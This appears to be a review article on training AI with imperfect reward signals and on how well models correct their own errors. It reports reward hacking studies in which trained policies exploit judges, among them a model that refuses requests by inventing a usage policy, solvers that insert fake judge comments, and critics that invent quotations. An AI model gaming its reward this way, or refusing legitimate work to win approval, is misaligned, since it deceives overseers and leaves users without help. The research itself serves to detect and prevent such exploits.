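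The judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Sometimes a judge accepted a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Other times it credited a claim the response never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. *MetaRubric* (2026) also found that judges gave high scores when required information was missing, and improved results on medical tasks by explicitly checking for that information.

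Mahmoud and colleagues found another warning sign that developers can check without a panel. They gave the policy the rubric while it answered, then measured how probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it peaked midway through training, around when the panel's scores did, while the training reward rose almost to the end.

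Mahmoud and colleagues ran each main condition only once, and the panel's members may share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in the reward to see when a model would exploit it. They used the judge's ordinary score to measure quality, and gave a response a bonus of 0.5 if it had a certain feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or praise for itself. They tried four biases on an instruction-following task and four on medical questions. The model began to exploit the bias between updates 68 and 478 in six of the eight runs, and never did in the other two.

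On the instruction-following task, exploitation began at update 116 for the particular words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the words appeared slightly more often in good responses than in bad ones, whereas self-praise was more common in bad ones. Training on good responses therefore spread the words from the start but initially suppressed self-praise. Although self-praise was exploited last, it did the most harm. The model then scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 31.7 before any training.

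Gupta and Joshi also gave an AI agent the training logs to search for signs of hacking. They report that it flagged all six exploited runs without being told what the judge favoured, presumably by using what it had already learned about good responses.

Judges that reason before they score are harder to exploit, but training can still produce a policy that exploits their weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a large one, which they treated as the standard of quality. Policies trained with small judges that scored without reasoning got rising rewards from those judges but falling scores from the large one. Policies trained with small judges that reasoned first scored highly with both those judges and the large one.

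The researchers found on inspection that the high scores came from a trick, which the scores alone would not have revealed. A Llama model with 8 billion weights had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and state that refusing was the right decision. This worked on the large judge and also on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate creative-writing benchmark, where the model beat an older Gemini model about 90% of the time.

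Some exploits are much cruder. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept responses that opened the way reasoning typically does. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

### When the rubric asks for the wrong thing

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong judge with the model it started from. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but it preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the responses as a whole, without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

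The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something in the response, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% was for making true claims or avoiding undesirable content. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in a response far more easily than all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones, and met more of the rubric items that rewarded content.

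This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not train a model on rubrics with different weights. The panel may also undervalue the extra detail a patient would want. But HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76% of its weight on what a response contains. A model can therefore improve on HealthBench while readers without a rubric find its responses worse, which is another reason to be cautious about the 31% gain.

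Leaving items out of a rubric seems less harmful than reversing their meaning. Gupta and Joshi report that training on reversed rubrics cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually. They compare reversed rubrics to a checker with a negative J, and incomplete ones to a checker with a small positive J.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

Developers can also train a model without an outside judge by using majority voting, which gives a reward of 1 to attempts that match the model's most common answer and 0 to the rest.

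Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment by Zuo and colleagues in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and gives the wrong answer 12 twice, the correct answer 15 once, and seven other wrong answers once each. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, so the two attempts that gave it are wrongly rewarded and the one that gave 15 wrongly gets 0. The other seven correctly get 0, so 70% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

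If the majority answer is correct, every reward is right. With 37% of labels correct and 92% of all rewards right, about 87% of the rewards on the wrongly labelled problems must have been right, assuming the same number of attempts at each problem. That can happen when wrong answers are scattered, because most of them don't match the wrong majority answer and so correctly go unrewarded.

The 92% overstates how good the signal is. In the example, the correct attempt fails and two of the nine wrong ones pass, so J is about −0.22 and training on this problem favours a wrong answer. For the method to work, the gains from problems whose majority answer is correct, where J is 1, must outweigh the harm from the rest.

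Over short training runs on small problem sets, models can improve without an exact check on their answers. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Part of the gain could be recall, as with this model's gains on MATH-500.

Longer runs usually make the model less accurate. The average reward is the share of attempts that agree with the majority, so a model can always raise it by giving more uniform answers, whether or not they are right. When the majority is wrong, the other wrong answers converge on it and are rewarded, so fewer of the rewards are correct. Gupta and Joshi report one run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates while the reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. He et al. (2026) found that on large problem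 sets, training collapsed within roughly 1,000 updates with every reward of this kind they studied, including rewards for the model's confidence in its own answers.

The damage may not show up in average accuracy for a while. In a study of three models, accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose, but the models stopped producing correct answers to 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%. They had become more consistent on problems they could already solve fairly often.

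A small amount of outside checking can prevent the collapse. Researchers who obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems avoided it when they chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. The proof check in *JURY-RL* had a similar effect.

An unreliable check can still help if developers use it to weight answers rather than discard them. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 25–39% of the answers that an automatic tool approved were correct. Giving those answers more weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer that the tool rejected made results worse. Techniques that used no outside information could delay collapse, but they couldn't correct an error that most of the model's attempts shared.

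### The probability of a reference answer

For some questions, a simple program can't compare a response with the written reference answer. A textbook may explain why a drug lowers blood pressure, but a student who answers correctly would use different words. Developers can let a model reason about the question, then measure the probability it assigns to the textbook's answer as the next words. The model earns more reward for reasoning that makes this answer more probable, and the method needs no judge.

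Gupta and Joshi describe a version called VeriFree, in which the reward is the model's probability of writing the entire reference answer. When a question has only one correct answer and one way to write it, this reward equals the average reward from an exact comparison, because the probability of writing the answer is the chance of passing.

Sound reasoning can earn little reward if the model would word the answer differently from the reference. For example, a model that has reasoned correctly and would write "the arteries widen" might give a low probability to the reference wording, "it relaxes the blood vessels". The method avoids the problem of a judge accepting wrong answers, but, like an exact comparison, it can wrongly reject correct ones. Adding a few equivalent answers to the reference helped VeriFree only slightly.

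A related method, RLPR, averages the probabilities of the individual tokens. If a model gives nine tokens of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.9 each and the last a probability of 0.01, the entire answer has a probability of about 0.004, but the average is 0.81. A single unexpected word therefore lowers the score much less. On general questions, RLPR had about a 90% chance of scoring a correct response higher than an incorrect one, compared with 69% for a model that compared answers and 61% for a rule-based checker. RLPR still scores correct paraphrases too low, and neither method can reward an answer for being better than the reference.

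### Outcomes that arrive later

Developers can reward a forecast once its outcome is known. To avoid waiting, they can use past questions settled after the model's pretraining data ends, provided the model can't look up the result.

A common penalty for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecast of 70% has a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. A forecast of 100% has a penalty of 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.30. Over many such questions, the honest forecast has the lower average penalty, even though the overconfident one has the lower penalty on about seven out of ten.

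GRPO can turn this noise into a bias. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group are 70% while the other half are 100%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every advantage +1 or −1, so the update doesn't reflect how badly the 100% forecast scores when the event doesn't happen. That forecast gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training would make it more common. Without the division, the 70% forecast has the higher average advantage. Gupta and Joshi note that the Dr. GRPO variant omits the division.

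Users' reactions arrive much sooner. Developers can reward responses that users approve of or that lead to longer conversations, without paying anyone to rate them. But users react to what they can see at the time. Someone who gets confident, mistaken tax advice may approve of it immediately and discover the mistake a year later, when nobody will connect it with the response. The review from ICLR Blogposts separates such feedback from paid ratings, and notes that training on it has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

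### Debate between models

In debate, developers train a critic to point out errors that the judge might otherwise miss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics. A Gemini model wrote a solution and then, with different instructions, a critique of it. A weaker Gemini model read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes were for the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training never used the answer key.

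| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, a modest gain of two percentage points. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training went on, whereas accuracy fell with the judge alone. This stability may matter more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

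Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

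The critic also needed a word limit. In early experiments without one, it wrote at great length and won almost every time because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It did so at first, then largely stopped because it received no reward for conceding.

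Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge tended to believe the critic. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, even though the solver also used capitals and made accusations. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. This critic improved only slowly. It could learn to recognise correct solutions but had trouble persuading the judge.

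Debate training also raised accuracy in similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training. Neither study shows whether debate works for treatment plans or essays, where the judge can't settle an objection by checking a calculation.

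*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on less technical claims, but didn't involve training. People chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, and reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single expert model that argued for the truth in some sessions and the falsehood in others didn't improve accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. People were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate, so their judgments would be a noisy reward.

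Theorists have proved that a judge with limited ability can in principle use a long enough debate to settle very hard problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that certifying an answer is different from training a model to find it, and argues that theories of debate should focus on learning.

### What each substitute costs and exposes

| Source of reward | Main cost | Errors it tends to expose | Errors it tends to miss |
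|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | People's time | Obvious mistakes and confusing writing | Errors that take longer to find than the rater has |
| Rubric and judge | Good rubrics and computing time | Missing content that the rubric lists | Faults that no item covers, and claims the judge wrongly reads into a response |
| Majority vote | Extra attempts | Occasional slips | Errors the model makes most of the time |
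| Probability of a reference answer | A written answer for each question | Reasoning that leads away from the reference | Errors in the reference itself |
| Later outcomes | Waiting, and many questions | Poor forecasts, once there are enough results | Poor reasoning behind a lucky forecast |
| Users' reactions | Very little | Problems that users notice at once | Harm that appears later |
| Debate | Longer and more complicated training | Flaws that a critic can explain briefly | Flaws that the critic can't find or the judge won't believe |

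Wen and colleagues paid their readers $1.50 to $3 per judgement. At that rate, rating eight responses to each of 10,000 questions would cost between $120,000 and $240,000, and the ratings would go out of date as training changed the model's responses. An AI judge can score new responses throughout training, but it needs hardware too. Liu and colleagues used 32 processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Debate requires still more computation because half of each training batch goes to the critic. Kenton and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

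Majority voting is much cheaper, but it misses the errors that a model makes most consistently, and sampling more attempts doesn't help. Developers may get more for their money by adding a few reliable labels, if they can tell which problems need them.

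## Tests of whether models can find and fix their own errors

After training, a model can correct a mistake by revising its answer. Its weights stay the same, so a successful revision improves that answer but doesn't make the model better at the next task. Some tests measure unaided self-correction, in which the model reviews its answer without any new information from outside. In others, the model revises after receiving a test result, a tool's output, or a comment from a person or another model.

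### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

Suppose a model works out a restaurant bill and gets the tip wrong. To correct the total, it has to notice that something is wrong, find the tip line, and recalculate it. If a test rejects the total, the model only has to find the line and recalculate it. If a comment also points to the tip, the model only has to recalculate.

In early tests, models were weaker at finding errors than at correcting them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, reported that leading models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, results improved across five reasoning tasks. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble finding the first mistake in a student's work even when they had a reference solution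 to compare it with. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, found that models find errors more reliably when they write their reasoning as separate, complete steps.

Repairing an error can be as hard as finding it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a small classifier used a model's internal activity to flag 200 arithmetic steps, of which 178 were wrong. When asked to recheck those steps, the model repaired at most 11.8% of the wrong ones. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that repaired 16.9% of its errors when told only that its answer was wrong. Marking the suspect words raised this to 19.9%. An automatic detector supplied these marks, which were only approximate, whereas Tyen and colleagues had supplied the true locations of the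 errors.

A model can also repair an error without noticing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on school-level mathematics. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and repaired 29.1%, probably because it solved the problems again when asked to check its solutions. Li asked the models to judge only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's high recognition rate may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong.

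The strongest of the three, a DeepSeek model, had the lowest repair rate. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, such as misreading the question, which a second look seldom fixes. That is plausible, but the DeepSeek model made only 30 errors and repaired five.

### The keep-and-repair model

The effect of a revision on accuracy depends on two probabilities. Let k be the probability that the model keeps a correct answer, and r the probability that it repairs a wrong one. If a share a of the answers is correct before the revision, the share afterwards is

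ak + (1 − a)r.

With repeated rounds, accuracy moves towards the point where the model spoils as many answers as it repairs:

r / (1 − k + r).

If a model keeps 95% of its correct answers in each round (k = 0.95) and repairs 10% of its wrong ones (r = 0.10), its accuracy approaches a limit of 0.10/(0.05 + 0.10), or 67%. A model that starts at 75% loses 3.75 percentage points in the first round by changing correct answers to wrong ones and gains 2.5 from repairs, so it falls to 73.75%. A model that starts at 50% loses 2.5 points and gains 5, so it rises to 52.5%. After five rounds, their accuracies are about 70% and 59%.

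A model that is usually right has few errors to fix, so revising its answers can lower its accuracy even if it makes only a small share of the correct ones wrong. For example, a model that starts at 95% accuracy and corrects 10% of its errors ends up less accurate if it also changes more than one in 190 of its correct answers to wrong ones.

With a reliable test, the model revises only the answers that fail and keeps every correct one, so k is 1 and the limit becomes 100% for any r above zero. If r is still 0.10, a model that starts at 50% accuracy reaches 83% after ten rounds.

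In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same limit, calling k the confidence level and r the critique score. They estimated both from one round of unaided revision, then predicted accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy, but adding a perfect checker brought it close to 100%.

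The formula assumes that r is the same in every round, which is false if a model can't repair some of its errors. Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy and can repair only half of its errors, each with a probability of 0.20 per round. In the first round, r is 0.10, as before, but accuracy can't rise above 75% even with a perfect test. A test that passes some wrong answers also lowers the limit, because the model never revises those answers.

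### Early gains that relied on the right answer

By 2023, several research groups had reported that models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these experiments had used the right answer to decide when the model should stop revising. They repeated the tests with and without this help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

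| Model and task | First answer | Revision stops at the right answer | Two rounds of unaided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Stopping revision once the model reaches the right answer sets k to 1, because the model never has a chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, a model could improve under this rule just by trying another option each time. The rule also requires having the right answers already, and someone who had them would have little reason to ask the model.

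Without this help, GPT-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues note that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer may push it towards another option. GPT-4's losses are less certain because the researchers tested it on only 200 questions per task, and its drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 answers.

Another reported gain came from unequal instructions. The task was to write a text that included certain concepts, and the request to revise explained the requirements more fully than the original request did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original request, first drafts scored 81.8 and revised drafts scored 75.1. They also compared debate among copies of a model with a majority vote, using nine responses for each method. Debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%. A fair test of revision therefore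 has to include the full requirements in the original request and give alternative methods the same number of responses.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work that showed models successfully correcting their own errors on general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting a model. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on tasks exceptionally suited to it.

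### Newer tests of unaided revision

Later studies report both gains and losses. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 82 combinations of 29 open-weight models and three tasks, and found that unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models and found that revision improved average results on every benchmark.

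Both studies counted how many answers the models repaired and how many they spoiled, which is enough to calculate k, r and the limit. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short passages, and BBEH contains difficult reasoning tasks. A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and solving it means finding values that satisfy all of them.

| Model and task | Correct before | k | r | Limit | Correct after one revision |
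|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 65% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 87% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 100% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 34% | 34.5% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller model changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 5% for the larger model. Even so, the smaller model's accuracy rose because it had few correct answers to lose, while the larger model's accuracy fell because it started above its limit, the point past which new errors outnumber corrections.

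However, 17.4% is a very low score for this Llama model on school-level problems. The test conditions probably lowered its score on first attempts, so some of the repairs were probably answers it could have given the first time. Zhang cautions that answer formats and length limits can change the counts, and checked only two of the 82 combinations record by record.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better on SAT because it could check its own answer without outside help, just by putting its values into each condition. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it was to verify answers in each BBEH subtask. Subtasks rated easier to verify tended to have larger average gains from revision (correlation 0.65). Wei treated ease of checking as a requirement for fast training, and it seems to help with revision for a similar reason.

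The wording of the request also affects k. Zhang tested five instructions on 11 models using BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. When instructions pushed the models harder to change their answers, the additional changes made more correct answers wrong than they fixed.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. It compares several revision methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. In one method, Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that would expose an error in its answer and then answers them. Without outside help, this method raised average accuracy from 86.5% to 92.2% on GSM8K and from 18.6% to 37.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Another method, Reflexion, run without its tools, lowered the GSM8K score to 67.6%.

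The gains may have little to do with finding errors. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning in the first answer raised accuracy to 92.0%, almost as much as Chain-of-Verification did. On GPQA, the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which left a lot of room for improvement, as with the smaller Llama model. But step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered the GPQA score, so extra reasoning alone does not explain that gain.

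### The same error in a model's own text and in a user's

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the needed knowledge or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by placing the same error in different positions. In the simplest items, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Harder items contained faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Tsui then checked whether the model reached the right answer as it continued.

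Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions the blind spot:

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text).

Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the correction rate averaged 64.5% lower for errors in a model's own replies than for the same errors in users' messages. With that drop, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28% in its own replies.

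Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge they needed to correct it. But every item contained an error, so the experiment could not measure how often the same word would have led models to change correct answers to wrong ones.

The 64.5% figure also comes from planted errors. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A person can plant an obvious mistake that a model would rarely make, while a model's own mistakes tend to be ones it would accept as correct.

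Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar method but reached a more favourable conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models often recovered. Both findings can be true if models correct many errors planted in their own text but would correct even more in a user's text.

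### When the feedback is correct

Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a successful revision. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but the researchers removed the final answer from its comments.

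Each model stopped as soon as it was right, so k was 1, and accuracy should have approached 100% if every error had a fair chance of being corrected. Instead, most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. After ten attempts, even the best models were 15–25% below their estimated ceiling on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 3–8% below it on GPQA. The ceiling is the accuracy a model would reach if it acted on all the feedback, allowing for faulty comments.

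On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong, although they could have found the answer by elimination. This is the pattern to expect when a model can't repair some of its errors. Making the models' choices more random and ruling out earlier answers helped but did not fully solve the problem. The researchers found no evidence that overconfidence or familiarity with the topic explained the repeated errors.

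Detailed comments still worked better than only marking answers wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when it received these comments and about 47% when it was told only that its answers were wrong. AIME has just 30 problems a year, so the difference is eight problems.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on rules that a program can check exactly, so the feedback was accurate. In one task, a model had to write a set number of words and include certain phrases. After each draft, a program reported how many words to add or cut and which phrases were missing. Other tasks required particular words in particular positions, or a set number of sentences with limits on their words or length. Each of the 19 models had eight revisions to meet every rule at once.

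| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

When Llama 3.1 8B revised drafts by Qwen3 14B, it met the length rules in 84.6% of cases. Qwen3 14B met them in 15.8% of cases when it revised the same drafts, so better first drafts don't explain the differences between models. Some models hardly responded to requests to change the length. One version of Qwen3 typically left the word count unchanged whether the program asked it to cut 10 words or add 20.

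Depending on the type of task, 79–90% of failed attempts included an exact copy of an earlier draft. When two models got stuck, the researchers deleted the earlier conversation except for the latest draft and its feedback. This raised the rate at which the models stopped repeating drafts by 42 and 49 percentage points, but the new drafts were often still wrong, and final success rose by only 11 and 5 points.

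*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and scored each answer against a checklist of about ten items. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 which items it had missed, its score rose from 18.7% to 98.4% by the fifth answer. A checklist item can name the missing content, so the model only has to add it, whereas the comments in *Feedback Friction* withheld the final answer and left the model to work it out.

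Studies of self-correction disagree in large part because they measure different things. Tests of unaided revision, such as those by Stav and colleagues and Tie and colleagues, report the net effect of repairing errors and spoiling correct answers, which depends on the model's starting accuracy. *Self-Correction Bench* measures repairs alone. The feedback experiments prevent changes to correct answers and measure how many errors a model can eventually repair. A model that spoils correct answers could therefore do badly at unaided revision but well when it can't change those answers.

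The models also differ. *Feedback Friction* tested Claude 3.7 and Llama models, which are much older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The strongest 2026 models have almost eliminated the problem on rules that a program can state exactly. But a word count shows what to change, whereas a comment on a competition problem may identify a bad step without supplying the idea needed to replace it.

### Training models to correct themselves

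Ordinary training examples contain few corrections. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in collections used for fine-tuning and found that the typical example had none. Tsui also counted them in two collections of solutions written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The typical example had 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. The improvement appeared on mathematics problems, even though more than 98% of the examples were on other subjects.

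Developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach models to correct their errors. An early method, SCoRe, trained models over successive attempts at a task. S²R, from 2025, trained models to check and correct their work, using feedback on final outcomes and on individual steps. Rewarding only the final answer may not teach correction, because a model can earn the same reward by getting its first answer right and repeating it.

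*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote between first reaching an answer and submitting one, using five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of these rechecks left the answer unchanged or confirmed that it was correct, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra text made up 17–48% of the models' total output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

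Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on worked solutions, cutting some off at the first answer and letting others continue to the sixth. All the training sets had the same number of tokens. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that longer solutions show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

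Tsui, by contrast, found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The difference may lie in when the correction happens. Kang and colleagues counted only changes made after a complete answer, so they treated any slip the model fixed while working as part of its first try. The errors Tsui planted were often obvious, whereas a reasoning model may already have fixed most of the errors it can notice by the time it reaches its own answer. Many of the answers that models confirmed were also correct, so a good reviewer would have left them alone.

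### Tasks without a built-in check

Models that can improve their own math answers don't reliably improve their answers to open-ended problems. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers on AIME 2024 without help, but on the more varied problems in *RefineBench* it gained only 0.8 percentage points over five answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, reaching 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 0.1 points. Some models made larger gains on law questions.

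These models could improve their answers when given a checklist, but without one they had trouble working out what was missing. A model can test a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but an essay on constitutional law has no similar test. The benchmark may miss some improvements, because a revision gets no credit for changes that no checklist item covers. Lee and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

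Models revise their own work better without outside help when the request names a particular fault than when it only says "check your answer". In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a small model to make its text less toxic. Toxicity fell and levelled off within about six rounds on average.

When no answer is clearly right, a model may fail to recognise good work and replace it. Stav and colleagues had models play Codenames, a word game in which a one-word clue should lead a partner to several target words. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues, it changed about 99% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, but the gain was statistically reliable for only two.

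## What the record of deployed AI systems shows

Wei's verifier's law predicts that AI will advance fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The achievements of AI systems up to late 2026 offer only a rough test of that prediction, because mathematics, programming and scientific research differ in many ways besides how visible their errors are.

### Mathematics and rebuilt games

Mathematics fits the prediction best. In mid-2025, AI's best-known achievement in the field was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved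 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

In October 2026, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that its model had attempted about 4,000. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. A system with that success rate would be useless in medicine, because nobody could pick out the good advice in time. In mathematics it produced more than 200 full solutions, because readers and programs can discard failed attempts. Some flawed proofs were still published, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and 14 others had needed repairs. Visible errors therefore help when a system is used as well as when it is trained, because they let people get good results from a system that usually fails.

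OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the results. One of these proofs shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a result that the November proof has since superseded. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the theorem is only nine lines. A mathematician can read those lines to confirm that they express the theorem, and rely on Lean to check the proof.

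Within mathematics, however, AI results have not been concentrated among the problems whose answers are easiest to check. A counterexample can refute a general claim, and a reader can often verify it much faster than a long proof, yet counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples were a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. One possible reason is that Lean makes a long proof almost as easy to check as a short one.

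Counts of solved problems also depend on how promptly people update the lists. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the site, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier.

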